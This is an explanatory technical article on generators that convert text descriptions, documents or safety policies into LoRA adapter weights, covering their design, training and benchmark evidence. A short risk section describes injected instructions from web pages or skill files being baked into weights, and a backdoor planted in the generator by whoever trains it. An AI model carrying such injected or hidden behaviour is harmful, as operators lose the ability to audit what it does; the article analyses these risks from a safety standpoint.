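# Risks of specifying AI behavior by generating parameters from natural-language descriptions

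## Prompts, fine-tuning and weights written from text

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its output depends on the text it receives and on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Someone who wants a model to behave in a particular way, such as answering only in French or refusing medical questions, can therefore change the input or the weights. In recent years researchers have also built systems that combine the two, in which a second network takes a written description of the desired behavior and outputs new weights for the first. The description may be one line about a task, a safety policy or a long document, and nobody has to collect examples or run a training job for it.

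Once those weights are in place, the language model usually no longer needs the description in its input. Whether it behaves as described then depends on how well the second network converted the description into weights, which a person cannot check by reading them.

### Three ways to instruct a model

The simplest method is to write an instruction into the prompt, ahead of the user's input. This is called an in-context instruction, and the pretrained model that receives it, whose weights stay fixed, is called the base model. Askell, Bai and colleagues, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), note that people can easily interpret a prompt, but that it takes up room in the model's limited context window and wastes computation. Ivison, Bhagia and colleagues quantify the waste in *HINT* (2022). If an instruction has t tokens and a user sends n inputs of i tokens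 each, a model that receives the instruction with every input processes n(t + i) tokens, while a model that processes the instruction only once processes t + ni. With a 500-token instruction and a thousand 100-token inputs, the totals are 600,000 and 100,500 tokens. Many current models can cache a shared prompt, which avoids much of the repeated computation but takes memory.

Fine-tuning changes the weights instead. A developer collects examples of the wanted behavior, and an optimizer adjusts the weights in many small steps to make those examples more probable. According to *Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025), someone must curate a dataset, the training is long and expensive, and the result is sensitive to the training settings. Full fine-tuning also produces a complete new copy of the model each time. A copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, takes about 350 gigabytes.

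Most developers who want to avoid that cost train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the base model's behavior when attached. The usual kind comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of big matrices that multiply the signals passing through it. LoRA leaves each such matrix W alone and adds a correction:

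W′ = W + αBA

Here B is a tall, thin matrix, A is a short, wide one, and the number α sets the strength of the correction. The inner dimension shared by B and A is the rank, r. Hu and colleagues start training with B at zero, so the adapter does nothing at first, and they use α/r in place of the α in the formula above.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, B has 4,096 × 8 entries and A has 8 × 4,096, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, or one for every 256 in the original. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count as r(n_in + n_out), for a matrix with n_in inputs and n_out outputs. A rank-8 correction is less expressive than a full-rank one because it can move the matrix's output in at most eight independent directions, but this is often enough. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or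 two sufficed where the full rank was 12,288. They calculated that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 need about 354 gigabytes of storage as LoRA adapters and 35 terabytes as full copies.

Training a LoRA adapter still takes examples and an optimizer. Using a generator requires neither. A generator is a trained network that takes text and outputs adapter weights, normally in a single forward pass (one run through the network, with no optimization). The usual kind is a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. *HyperTuning* (Phang, Mao and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this approach with full fine-tuning, where the optimizer changes every weight of the model, and adapter training, where it changes only a small set, φ. In HyperTuning, a separate model produces φ from a task definition or a few examples, and the optimizer changes only that separate model, during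 an earlier training phase that covers many tasks. That phase takes a lot of computation but happens only once, and each new description afterwards takes little.

### Training a model to act as if it had read the text

Fine-tuning a model on the text of an instruction fails to get that instruction into its weights, and Askell and colleagues explain why with a toy case. A model that has the list 1, 2, …, 63 in its prompt gives a very high probability to 64 as the next number. A model fine-tuned on the same list does not give 64 a high probability when it starts a new text; it has only learned that lists like this one are more common than it previously predicted. By the same logic, training on the sentence "Refuse medical questions" mostly makes a model more likely to write that sentence.

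Their remedy was context distillation, which trains a model to answer without a text as it would with that text in its prompt. Training moves the unprompted model's probabilities toward those of the prompted model. The distilled model did about as well as the prompted one on many evaluations, though not all. Contractors who compared the two in conversation preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time, which the paper describes as weak evidence of a small loss in performance.

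*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) measured a larger loss on task instructions. Answers on ten language tasks were scored by Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. The teacher, with the instructions and four worked examples in its prompt, scored 43.4. The student, which was given only the raw input, scored 9.0 before distillation and 34.7 after it. Distillation therefore retained about three quarters of the prompt's benefit, and the student processed 11 times fewer tokens.

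Context distillation is slow, however, because each new text needs its own training run. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) found that distilling a short reading passage took around 40 seconds in the most favorable setup and more than 100 seconds when a model first had to write practice questions. Their generator, trained to imitate the outcome of distillation, took less than a second.

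### From hypernetworks to policy generators

The idea that one network could set the weights of another is older than language models. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed "fast weights", where one network produces context-dependent weight changes for a second. Ha, Dai and Le (2016) named the modern version in *HyperNetworks* and trained both networks together by gradient descent. In one experiment, a hypernetwork with 4,240 parameters generated 12,544 weights of an image classifier, which then classified handwritten digits with 99.24% accuracy, compared with 99.28% for a classifier trained normally. The hypernetwork's input was a list of four numbers learned during training, rather than text.

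Ye and Ren (2021), in *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description*, replaced such numbers with a sentence. They judged that generating a whole language model from a description was infeasible but that generating a small adapter was feasible. They used an older type of adapter, a miniature network inserted into each layer. They chose this approach partly because models given a task description in the prompt can do worse when someone paraphrases it.

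The next systems were meant to remove the description from the prompt altogether, which proved hard. Ye and Ren had kept it there alongside the adapter. Phang and colleagues generated either LoRA adapters or prefixes, which are learned vectors that a model treats like extra context. Ivison and colleagues report that removing the instruction from the model's input in that work greatly reduced performance. HINT (2023) recovered most of the lost performance by keeping an encoded copy of the instruction available to the model while it generated its answer.

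Text-to-LoRA, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, brought the approach to current chat-style models in 2025 by generating a LoRA adapter from only a description of the task. The range of inputs then widened quickly. Doc-to-LoRA takes documents, and *Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) takes sets of safety policies. *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) compiles the specification of a small text-processing function, such as flagging urgent messages, into an adapter for a model with 0.6 billion weights. *vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) converts written criticism of an AI agent's failed attempts into an adapter for its next attempt. It also cites parallel work on code repositories and on skills, the reusable written procedures that agents follow. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) mentions generators for video and a setting where one agent edits another agent's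 weights instead of giving it advice.

Not all of these systems remove the text from the prompt. Zhang and colleagues' system uses a generated adapter but also places a cleaned-up restatement of the specification in front of every input. This makes it hard to know whether the adapter or the text produced a given behavior, so a good result for the whole system does not necessarily mean that the generated weights work well.

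### Why developers want it

Sakana AI's announcement presents *Text-to-LoRA* as a way for people without technical training or large computers to specialize a model in plain language. For companies, the appeal is more that they can avoid training many separate models. Pathmanathan and Huang consider a commercial service whose users fall under different safety policies depending on their location, age and preferences. With n policies there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, so a service with ten policies would need 1,024 separately trained models. Putting the policies in the prompt avoids this but makes every query longer. In their test on a reasoning model with 7 billion weights, the average query took about 2,082 tokens with policies in the prompt and 577 with a generated adapter, and one generator served all the combinations.

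Storing a text in an adapter instead of the prompt also saves memory. The small model that Charakorn and colleagues used for Doc-to-LoRA needed more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory to answer a question about a 128,000-token text in its prompt, but less than 50 megabytes with the text in an adapter. They suggest that safety and alignment prompts are "prime candidates" for conversion, since such prompts otherwise have to stay in the context window for as long as the model is in service. But a safety prompt that converts badly leaves the model without a rule its operator believes it has, which is a more serious failure than a wrong answer about a document.

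The proposals also differ in what they store. Zhang and colleagues store the generated weights. Each compiled function is a file of about 23 megabytes that a developer can save, put under version control and ship like any software library. Wen and colleagues prefer to store the text. They write that adapters can be "represented, stored, and edited in natural language", and the weights need to exist only while in use. In this approach, the description serves as source code, and a person who edits a sentence expects the behavior to change accordingly.

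### Faithfulness and how to measure it

That expectation holds only if the adapter is faithful, which is to say that the adapted model behaves as the description says, with nothing important missing or added. Context distillation supplies a way to put a number on this. Let c be the description, x a user's input and y a response. Write p(y | x, c) for the probability that the base model gives response y with the description in its prompt, and p′(y | x) for the probability that the same model gives y with the adapter attached and no description. The gap is

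KL( p(y | x, c) ‖ p′(y | x) ), averaged over inputs x.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the responses the prompted model would give, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the prompted model divided by its probability under the adapted one. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior differs more. Suppose the description tells the model to refuse medical questions, and the prompted model refuses a particular question 90% of the time while the adapted model refuses it 60% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. Doc-to-LoRA's training minimizes this divergence across a large collection of texts and questions.

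Two features of the formula matter for safety. First, it is much better at detecting behaviors the adapted model has lost than behaviors it has gained. If the prompted model adds a warning to 5% of its answers and the adapted model never does, the divergence is infinite. If the adapted model does something in 5% of its answers that the prompted model never does, the divergence is only about 0.05. Second, the formula averages over inputs that someone has to choose. Researchers normally have a language model write questions relevant to the text, as Doc-to-LoRA did, so the measure would miss damage on unrelated subjects and behavior that appears on one input in a million.

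A deeper problem is that the prompted model, which serves as the standard of comparison, may misinterpret the description, and an adapter that copies it perfectly will copy the mistake. Misinterpretation is common enough to worry about. Wen and colleagues observed that their agent often struggled to follow written advice in its prompt, whether the advice was good or bad, and Askell and colleagues did not expect prompting to produce fully aligned behavior. A small gap between the adapter and the prompted model therefore shows that little was lost in converting the text into weights, but not that the model does what the writer intended.

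An adapter could also score badly on the divergence because it follows the description more closely than the prompted model does. This could happen with a generator like that of Wen and colleagues, which was trained on actions from successful attempts. They found that the same advice guided the agent better as weights than as prompt text. Judging whether an adapter does what the description's writer intended requires a standard outside the model. Zhang and colleagues had people answer 100 of their test items from the original specifications. The human answers matched the reference outputs on 92, even though 98 of the descriptions counted as unambiguous. Perfect agreement is therefore probably too much to expect of any measure, but a check like this at least starts from what a person takes the words to mean.

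### What can go wrong between text and weights

Anyone deploying a generated adapter faces four questions. The most basic is faithfulness, and another is sensitivity to wording. A generator will generally produce different weights for two sentences that mean the same thing to a lawyer. Ye and Ren hoped in 2021 that generated adapters would reduce the effect of paraphrasing, but the generator is another trained network between the words and the behavior, and it could just as easily increase that effect.

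Injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted party as an instruction, is already a problem for prompts. With a generator, instructions from a web page or a downloaded skill file could end up in the weights and keep affecting the model's behavior after the text has left the conversation. The generator itself could also be attacked. Whoever trains or tampers with it could plant a backdoor (hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present) that the description would not reveal.

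The remaining question is auditability, or whether the text is a reliable record of what the weights do. A regulator can read a safety policy but not a 23-megabyte file of numbers, so will be strongly tempted to inspect the policy and assume the weights implement it. Even a team that keeps every description would also need to keep the exact version of the generator that produced each adapter, because a retrained generator can turn the same description into different weights.

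## How a generator turns a description into an adapter

Text-to-LoRA is the simplest of the current generators, and most later designs change one of its parts. A text encoder turns the description into a list of numbers. A small network then turns that list into the matrices A and B for one weight matrix of the base model, and does the same for every other matrix the adapter modifies. The network does not receive the description itself, so it cannot recover anything the encoder leaves out.

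### From a sentence to A and B

The encoder is gte-large-en-v1.5, a publicly available model that converts text into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers. The list is the same length for a one-line task summary as for a ten-page policy. Encoders of this kind learn to give similar lists to passages with similar meanings. This encoder's parameters stay fixed while the generator trains.

*LoRA Adapters On Tap*, a newsletter article about the system, quotes a training description for math word problems. The description begins "This task challenges your problem-solving abilities through mathematical reasoning" and then recommends reading each scenario carefully. It gives a subject and a general approach, but almost no rules that an outsider could check the model against.

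The network also needs to know which weight matrix it is writing for. Text-to-LoRA therefore appends two more lists to the embedding, one for the type of matrix (the module type) and one for the layer. In the notation used by the machine-learning blogger chanmuzi, whose notes cover the paper in detail, the network's input is

φ = concat[ f(z), E[m], E[l] ]

Here z is the description and f(z) is its embedding. E[m] and E[l] are lists of numbers that the system learns during training for module type m and layer l, and they stay the same for every description. The network is a multilayer perceptron, a plain stack of layers with no attention mechanism. It outputs A and B for the one matrix that m and l identify.

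The main experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, as the base model. The adapter changes the query and value matrices of the attention mechanism in each layer, 64 matrices in total. A query matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, so changing it at rank 8 takes 65,536 numbers, as calculated earlier. A value matrix has 1,024 outputs, so changing it takes 8 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 40,960. The whole adapter comes to 3,407,872 numbers, which agrees with the 3.4 million given in *Zhyper* (Abdalla, Frey and colleagues, 2025).

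Most of the generator's parameters are in its output layer, which produces all the numbers in the adapter. Charakorn and colleagues built three variants that differ in how much the output layer produces at a time. Variants that produce smaller pieces need extra learned lists of numbers in their input to mark which piece they are producing.

| Variant | Trainable parameters | Output for one input | Inputs needed for a full rank-8 adapter |
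|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 55 million | A and B for one matrix | 64 |
| Medium | 34 million | Either A or B for one matrix | 128 |
| Small | 5 million | One row of A or one column of B | 1,024 |

All three variants process their inputs as a single batch, so generating a full adapter still takes one forward pass. The small variant is barely larger than one adapter, and chanmuzi notes that its scores slipped when the number of training tasks reached 479, probably because it had run out of capacity. In every variant, the network computes each piece separately, so any coordination between the pieces for, say, layers 5 and 20 has to come from the shared embedding.

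### Copying adapters or training through the base model

Charakorn and colleagues trained the generator in two ways. In reconstruction training, they started with a library of adapters, one per task, that an optimizer had already produced. The generator received a task's description and had to reproduce the numbers in that task's adapter. The loss was the absolute difference between its output and those numbers.

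Supervised training needs no library. The generator writes an adapter, the adapted base model processes examples of the described task, and the loss depends on how much probability it gives to the correct answer:

minimize over θ:  E[ −log p(y | x; W + H_θ(z)) ]

The average is over tasks, their descriptions z, and their examples, each with an input x and a correct answer y. H_θ(z) is the generated update, and W is the base model's frozen weights. The error signal passes back through the base model to the adapter, then to the generator's weights, θ.

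Charakorn and colleagues found that after training on nine adapters, the generator could produce versions that matched the originals' scores. On unfamiliar tasks, it averaged 61.8%, compared with 66.3% for supervised training, according to The Decoder's *New method adapts language models without training*.

Part of the explanation is that many different pairs of A and B produce exactly the same change in the model. For example, if a rank-1 adapter has the column (2, 1) as B and the row (3, 5) as A, their product has the rows (6, 10) and (3, 5). Flipping every sign, so that B is (−2, −1) and A is (−3, −5), leaves the product unchanged. If two tasks with nearly identical descriptions have these two adapters in the library, a generator trained to copy both has contradictory targets, even though the adapters behave identically. Under a squared-error loss, the best output for both tasks is the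 average of the two adapters, which is zero everywhere and so does nothing. Under the absolute-error loss that Text-to-LoRA uses, the zero adapter scores exactly as well as either working adapter.

The general statement, which Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAGen*, use as the starting point for their design, is that for any invertible r × r matrix R,

(BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA

At rank 8, R has 64 free entries. Each of the 64 weight matrices in the Mistral adapter therefore has a 64-dimensional family of factor pairs that give the same weight update, and the optimizer that built the library reached one of them more or less by accident. Starting every adapter in the library from the same random A would probably reduce the problem but not remove it.

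Charakorn and colleagues had a different explanation. As chanmuzi reports, they found almost no correlation between how similar two descriptions are and how similar the corresponding adapters' weights are. They suggested that adapters for related tasks settle into different local minima, meaning separate solutions that work about equally well. Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with one representative task and 111 others, on the model FLAN-T5-large. The correlation was again near zero for A and B, but clearly positive for their product BA. If separate minima were the only cause, the products should have shown little correlation too, so the choice of factors seems to explain much of the problem, although this evidence comes from a single task on a single base model.

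Supervised training avoids both problems. The adapted model's output depends only on BA, so every equivalent pair has the same loss. The generator can therefore produce related adapters for related tasks, even if separate training runs would have ended far apart. Supervised training also focuses on the errors that affect behavior, whereas a copying loss penalizes an error in an unimportant weight as heavily as one in a crucial weight.

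Supervised training has a weakness, though, when exact wording matters. Each of the 479 training datasets comes with 128 descriptions, all paired with the same examples, and the generator gets the lowest loss by treating the 128 as equivalent. This should make it more tolerant of harmless rewording, but it should also teach it to ignore details that appear in only some of the descriptions. Training teaches the generator to respond to a small difference in wording only where two tasks have similar descriptions but different correct answers. The generator may therefore treat a qualification such as "unless the user is a pharmacist" as a stylistic variation.

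### How much one embedding can determine

There is also a limit on what a generator of this type can write, which training cannot remove. *Text-to-LoRA* has the general form h(g(s)), in the notation of *Parametric Skills* (2026), a system for converting agents' skill files. A frozen encoder g maps the text s to an embedding z of d numbers, and the network h maps z to all the A and B matrices, which contain P numbers in total. The lists for layer and module type are the same for every description, so they are constants inside h, and the adapter depends only on z.

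If the embedding changes by a small amount δ, the adapter changes by approximately Jδ, where J is the P × d matrix of derivatives of h. Because J has only d columns, its rank is at most d, so near any generated adapter, a change in the description can move the weights in at most d independent directions. The set of all adapters the generator can produce also has dimension at most d, because networks built from smooth or piecewise-linear functions cannot raise the dimension of their input.

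With d = 1, the possible adapters would lie along a curve, which could pass near many useful points but could not fill even a plane. In *Text-to-LoRA*, d is 1,024 and P is 3,407,872. Subtracting 64 redundant dimensions for each of the 64 matrices leaves 3,403,776 dimensions of distinct updates, about 3,300 times as many as the embedding can control. An optimizer can in principle reach any point in that space, while a description can reach only the points on the generator's 1,024-dimensional surface.

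The output layer further limits which adapters the generator can produce. The large variant has 55 million parameters and must output 65,536 numbers for a query matrix, which leaves fewer than 840 parameters per number. Each output number needs one parameter for every unit in the last hidden layer, so that layer has fewer than 840 units. Every A and B the generator produces for a query matrix, in any layer and for any description, is therefore a weighted sum of the same fixed patterns, of which there are fewer than 840.

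A thousand dimensions is a lot, so a generator may not lose anything important. Charakorn and colleagues built the system on the hypothesis that adapters for different tasks share an underlying mechanism. If useful adapters do lie close to some low-dimensional surface, a generator can learn that surface and lose little by staying on it. But it can still produce only a small subset of the adapters LoRA can express, and the training tasks determine which subset. A behavior unlike anything in training may have no good adapter in that subset, in which case no description will produce one.

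For a safety policy, I would expect the encoder to be a bigger problem than the count of dimensions.

The encoder learned to place similar passages close together. "Answer medical questions but never state a dose" and "Answer medical questions and always state a dose" share a topic and most of their words, so the encoder may give them nearly the same numbers. The generator would then have to turn a very small difference in its input into a large difference in behavior.

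Zhyper restricts the output even more, on purpose. Abdalla and colleagues train one A and one B for each weight matrix and share them across all descriptions. The generator writes only a list z of r numbers to go between them:

ΔW = B · diag(z) · A

At rank 8, that makes eight numbers for each matrix and 512 for the whole adapter, so the dimension limit falls from 1,024 to 512. A description can strengthen, weaken or reverse eight fixed directions in each matrix, but it cannot replace any of them or add a ninth. This restriction reduces the number of trainable parameters to 4.2 million, compared with 55 million for Text-to-LoRA at the same rank. The system's average benchmark score is about half a point lower than that of a rank-16 Text-to-LoRA.

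A second version puts a full 8 × 8 matrix between B and A. Abdalla and colleagues argue that this version can approximate any LoRA adapter and that its small output should make it less prone to overfitting. The first claim holds only if A and B can change along with the middle matrix, but the second treats only the middle matrix as adjustable. In a trained generator, A and B are fixed, so a description controls at most 64 numbers for each weight matrix.

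### Different inputs and different targets

*Drag-and-Drop LLMs* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the description with a batch of 32 to 128 unlabeled prompts from the task, such as science questions without the answers. A frozen encoder, Sentence-BERT, embeds the prompts, and a stack of convolutional layers gradually reshapes the result to the dimensions of a LoRA adapter. The embeddings of many prompts give the generator much more input than a single list of 1,024 numbers would.

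The prompts identify the dataset, which works when the questions make the task obvious, but they don't show how the model should respond. A batch of customer complaints looks the same whether the company wants to offer refunds or refuse them. Liang and colleagues tried adding the answers, but accuracy on a science test fell from 51.6% to 27.0%. They attribute the drop to the answers being mostly single letters from A to D, which made the datasets harder to tell apart.

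This generator learns to reproduce saved adapters by minimizing squared error. Liang and colleagues collect several checkpoints from each continuous training run, so the factors of those checkpoints are probably close to one another. Adapters for different datasets come from separate runs and lack this connection. The range of training tasks is also very narrow. The common-sense reasoning tests used seven datasets and left one out each time, so the generator had six to learn from.

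LoRAGen also starts from a description, but it first generates a compressed version of the adapter. Huang and colleagues train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an adapter into a shorter list of numbers (a latent) and a decoder expands it again. They then train a diffusion model to produce latents that match descriptions. The diffusion model starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the embedding of the description. The decoder expands the final latent into an adapter.

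To get around the ambiguity of A and B, they compare the products. One loss measures whether the decoded update points in the same direction as the original:

1 − ⟨ΔŴ, ΔW⟩ / (‖ΔŴ‖ ‖ΔW‖)

Here ΔŴ is the decoded update, ΔW is the original, and the fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. Another loss compares their largest singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its main directions. Each loss has the same value for every equivalent pair of factors. In the test on unfamiliar tasks, adding both losses raised average accuracy from 36.6% to 40.2%.

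The generator needed the direction loss to produce useful adapters. When Huang and colleagues trained it with the singular-value loss alone, the adapted model scored 36.9% on seven familiar tasks, about the same as the base model's 36.8%, because the adapters had the right strengths but the wrong directions. With both losses, the score was 96.0%.

Because LoRAGen uses random noise, it produces a different adapter each time it is given the same description. Huang and colleagues report averages over three samples. The description doesn't fully specify the adapter, since the variation in the weights comes from the noise and not the text. To reproduce a particular adapter, a developer would have to store the random seed along with the description and the generator.

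### Using the base model to process the whole text

Doc-to-LoRA drops the separate encoder. It runs the text through the frozen base model and uses the activations, the numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer. For a text of N tokens, the generator receives N lists of numbers per layer instead of one list for the whole text. Charakorn and colleagues write the training objective as

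minimize over φ:  E_(c, D_c) E_(x, y) [ J(x, y, c) ]

J(x, y, c) = KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_{θ+H_φ(c)}(y | x) )

J is the faithfulness gap defined earlier, and the outer average extends it from a single text to a large collection. D_c is the set of questions and prompted responses for the text c, θ is the base model's weights, and φ is the generator's weights. According to chanmuzi, the collection held about 900 million tokens of educational web pages and yielded roughly 100 million combinations of text, question and response. Training took five days on eight high-end GPUs.

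Text-to-LoRA learns from the correct answers in a dataset, while Doc-to-LoRA learns from the base model's own prompted behavior. Training on dataset answers can push the model beyond what it would do with a prompt, but it can also teach habits that no description mentions. Charakorn and colleagues point to an earlier generator, Generative Adapter, which learned from reference answers and gave much shorter responses than the base model. The shorter responses raised its overall score even though they contained less of the correct information.

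The generator has to turn a text of any length into matrices of fixed size, and it does this by cross-attention. It holds r learned query vectors, the same for every text. Each query assigns a weight to every token and collects a weighted average of the tokens' activations, which gives r latent vectors:

U_l = XAttn( Q, K(Z_{l−1}), V(Z_{l−1}) )

Z_{l−1} contains the activations that enter layer l, Q contains the queries, and K and V are learned linear maps. An output layer then converts each latent vector into one row of A and the matching column of B, so the adapter's rank equals the number of latents. The full system repeats the cross-attention in eight blocks, has 309 million trainable parameters, and adapts one matrix per layer at rank 8.

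The generator has to summarize up to 8,000 tokens in eight latents per layer. This doesn't limit an adapter to eight rules, because one direction can contribute to several behaviors and there are many layers. But long and short policies get the same number of latents, so the generator has to leave out some of the detail in a long policy.

Longer texts go through in chunks. The generator writes an adapter for each chunk separately, and the system stacks the A matrices on top of each other and places the B matrices side by side. With K chunks the rank becomes rK, so a 32,000-token text in four chunks gets a rank-32 adapter. Multiplying out the stacked matrices gives

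BA = B⁽¹⁾A⁽¹⁾ + B⁽²⁾A⁽²⁾ + … + B⁽ᴷ⁾A⁽ᴷ⁾

The combined update is the sum of the separate ones. This works if each chunk contains independent facts. In a test with a four-digit number hidden in a long text, retrieval stayed close to perfect up to 40 chunks, although training had used at most eight. But the clauses of a policy depend on one another. For example, an early chunk might forbid discussing drug doses, and a late one might say that "the restriction in section 2" does not apply to pharmacists. The generator converts the exemption into weights without access to the restriction, so adding the two updates will give the intended rule only by chance.

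Doc-to-LoRA's training also covered a narrow range of uses, since its texts were documents and its questions asked about their contents. Charakorn and colleagues tested it outside that range by converting the question into weights and leaving the document in the prompt. The model still produced much of the correct answer, with a recall of 0.587 against 0.740 in the normal arrangement, but it added so much other text that precision fell from 0.720 to 0.044. A question is closer to an instruction than a document is, so this result is a reason to be cautious about giving policies to a generator trained only on documents.

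*SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a different feature of Doc-to-LoRA. Doc-to-LoRA computes each layer's adapter from the activations that enter that layer, so the early layers' adapters cannot use anything the model computes in later layers. The first layer's adapter comes from the token embeddings alone, before the model has combined the words. In ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, the change to an early layer depends on all the layers after it.

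SHINE appends learned memory tokens to the text and runs everything through the base model, with an extra adapter trained for this step. It then collects the memory tokens' activations from every layer. A small transformer mixes these activations, alternating between layers and tokens, so information from late layers can reach the adapters for early ones. Finally, the system cuts the result into pieces and reshapes them into the adapters' A and B matrices.

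Liu and colleagues choose the number of memory tokens so that the activations are at least as numerous as the adapter's weights:

M = ⌈ rD / H ⌉

D is the sum of the input and output sizes of all the matrices in one layer, and H is the length of each token's activation list. For the base model Qwen3-8B, D is 75,776 and H is 4,096, so a rank-8 adapter needs 148 memory tokens. Over 36 layers, the memory tokens supply about 21.8 million numbers, exactly as many as the adapter contains. The paper therefore describes the design as free of bottlenecks. That is fair as a statement about capacity, but enough capacity does not guarantee that the right content reaches the adapter. On a question-answering test, the base model scored 69.4 with the text in its prompt and 55.6 with a SHINE adapter.

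Which parts of a description reach the adapter depends on the generator's training. SHINE's pretraining has two tasks that matter for faithfulness. In one, the adapted model has to recite the original text from the adapter alone. *Parametric Skills* starts with a similar exercise for skill files. A model that can recite a policy may still not obey it, so later training has to teach it to do so. In the other task, the generator receives a text with the last 10% to 30% cut off, and the adapted model has to produce the whole text, including the missing part. Liu and colleagues added this task to prevent overfitting, and it takes up about half of pretraining. It also rewards the generator for encoding plausible content that was not in the text it received. That may be harmless for an encyclopedia article, but with a safety policy the generator could invent a clause.

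For texts longer than about 1,150 tokens, Liu and colleagues built a version called SHINE-R, which processes chunks in order. Each chunk yields one adapter to keep and another that changes how the base model processes later chunks. The adapter for a late exemption can therefore reflect an early restriction, which Doc-to-LoRA does not allow. The adapter for the restriction still cannot reflect the exemption, because the system saves that adapter before it processes the exemption. A policy might produce different adapters depending on whether its exceptions come before or after its rules.

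## How well generated adapters do the described task

Most of the published evidence on generated adapters is benchmark accuracy. Researchers give the generator a description of a task it was not trained on, attach the resulting adapter to the base model and count correct answers. Scores usually rise, but not necessarily because of the description. A generator trained on hundreds of tasks can learn changes that help the base model on almost any test, such as giving a short answer in the expected format, and include them in every adapter regardless of the description. The most useful baseline is therefore an adapter that has had the same training but uses no description.

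### How much the description adds in Text-to-LoRA

As a baseline, Charakorn and colleagues trained one ordinary LoRA adapter on all 479 training tasks and used it unchanged on every test. On eight benchmarks with Mistral-7B-Instruct, *LoRA Adapters On Tap* reports average scores of 60.0% with no adapter, 71.9% with the shared adapter, 73.9% with generated adapters and 75.8% with adapters trained for each benchmark. The benchmarks include school science questions, physical common sense, reading comprehension and short Python programs.

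The shared adapter's portion of the possible gain is

(71.9 − 60.0) / (75.8 − 60.0) = 11.9 / 15.8 ≈ 75%

Three quarters of the benefit of task-specific training is available without any description. Generated adapters achieve 88% of that benefit (13.9 of 15.8 points), so the description adds about 2.0 points. The Decoder reports that generated adapters reach about 98% of the performance of task-specific ones, but this figure compares total scores, and the base model with no adapter already reaches 79%.

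A wider set of ten benchmarks adds math word problems (GSM8K) and a second programming test (HumanEval). On this set, the base model scored 55.8% with a plain prompt, 60.6% with the description in the prompt, 66.3% with the shared adapter and 67.7% with generated adapters. Most of the generated adapters' advantage over prompting comes from the 479 training tasks, because the shared adapter gains 10.5 points over the plain prompt without using a description. The gains of 11.9 points from generated adapters and 4.8 from prompting therefore don't show that a description works much better as weights than as prompt text.

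Abdalla and colleagues reran both methods on the ten benchmarks while testing Zhyper. Text-to-LoRA averaged 66.4%, Zhyper 65.9% and the shared adapter 65.4%. They found no significant difference among the three using a Friedman test, which checks whether the methods' average rankings across the benchmarks differ by more than chance would explain. Ten benchmarks are too few to detect a small effect reliably, so the descriptions may still have helped a little. Text-to-LoRA had an advantage over the shared adapter because its adapters had rank 16 rather than rank 8.

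The description may have mattered on the two programming tests, where Text-to-LoRA beat the shared adapter by 3.3 and 2.7 points. On the other eight benchmarks its average lead was only 0.2 points, and the shared adapter scored higher on three of them, including GSM8K. Task-specific training helps most on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. The base model scored 49.7%, the shared adapter 63.4%, the generated adapter 64.9% and the task-trained adapter 87.9%. Using the description therefore added only 1.5 points to the shared adapter's score, compared with 24.5 points for training on HellaSwag's own examples.

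An older system, Hyperdecoders, generates a separate adapter for each question and uses no task description. In the original Text-to-LoRA comparison, it scored 67.3% on the same ten benchmarks, almost as high as Text-to-LoRA's 67.7%. At least on tests like these, a generator can apparently get about as much useful information from the question as from the description. Giving the generator a mismatched or random description and measuring how far the score falls would test the description's effect more directly.

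### Baselines in other studies

Studies of other generators use different baselines, some of which are much easier to beat. Each row in the table below has its own base model and tests, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| System and base model | Unseen test | No adapter | Adapters not made for the test | Generated adapter | Adapters trained for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-LoRA, Mistral-7B | Eight benchmarks | 60.0 | 71.9 | 73.9 | 75.8 |
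| Zhyper, Mistral-7B | Ten benchmarks | 55.8 | 65.4 | 65.9 | – |
| Drag-and-Drop LLMs, Qwen2.5-0.5B | ARC-Challenge (science) | 38.3 | 39.5 | 51.6 | 40.7 |
| Drag-and-Drop LLMs, Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K (math) | 64.4 | 42.9 | 66.3 | – |
| LoRAGen, FLAN-T5-large | Six text tasks | 34.7 | – | 40.2 | 96.0 |

In the Drag-and-Drop rows, the fourth column is the average score of separate adapters that Liang and colleagues trained on other datasets. They measure their headline gains against this average. The generated adapters scored 21.0 points higher across seven common-sense tests, but the baseline is very low. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the other adapters averaged 13.5%, when guessing would get about half right. A score that low almost certainly means that most answers were in the wrong format, perhaps because the adapters had learned to answer with a letter. The generated adapter scored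 44.9%, which is much higher but still no better than guessing.

The comparison with the unmodified base model is more informative. On GSM8K, the base model scored 64.4%, adapters for other math datasets scored 42.9%, and the generated adapter scored 66.3%. The generated adapter therefore gained 23.4 points over the other adapters but only 1.9 points over the base model. The gain over the base model was larger on ARC-Challenge, at 13.3 points. There the generated adapter also beat an adapter trained on ARC-Challenge itself for about 75 steps, although one trained for 300 steps did slightly better.

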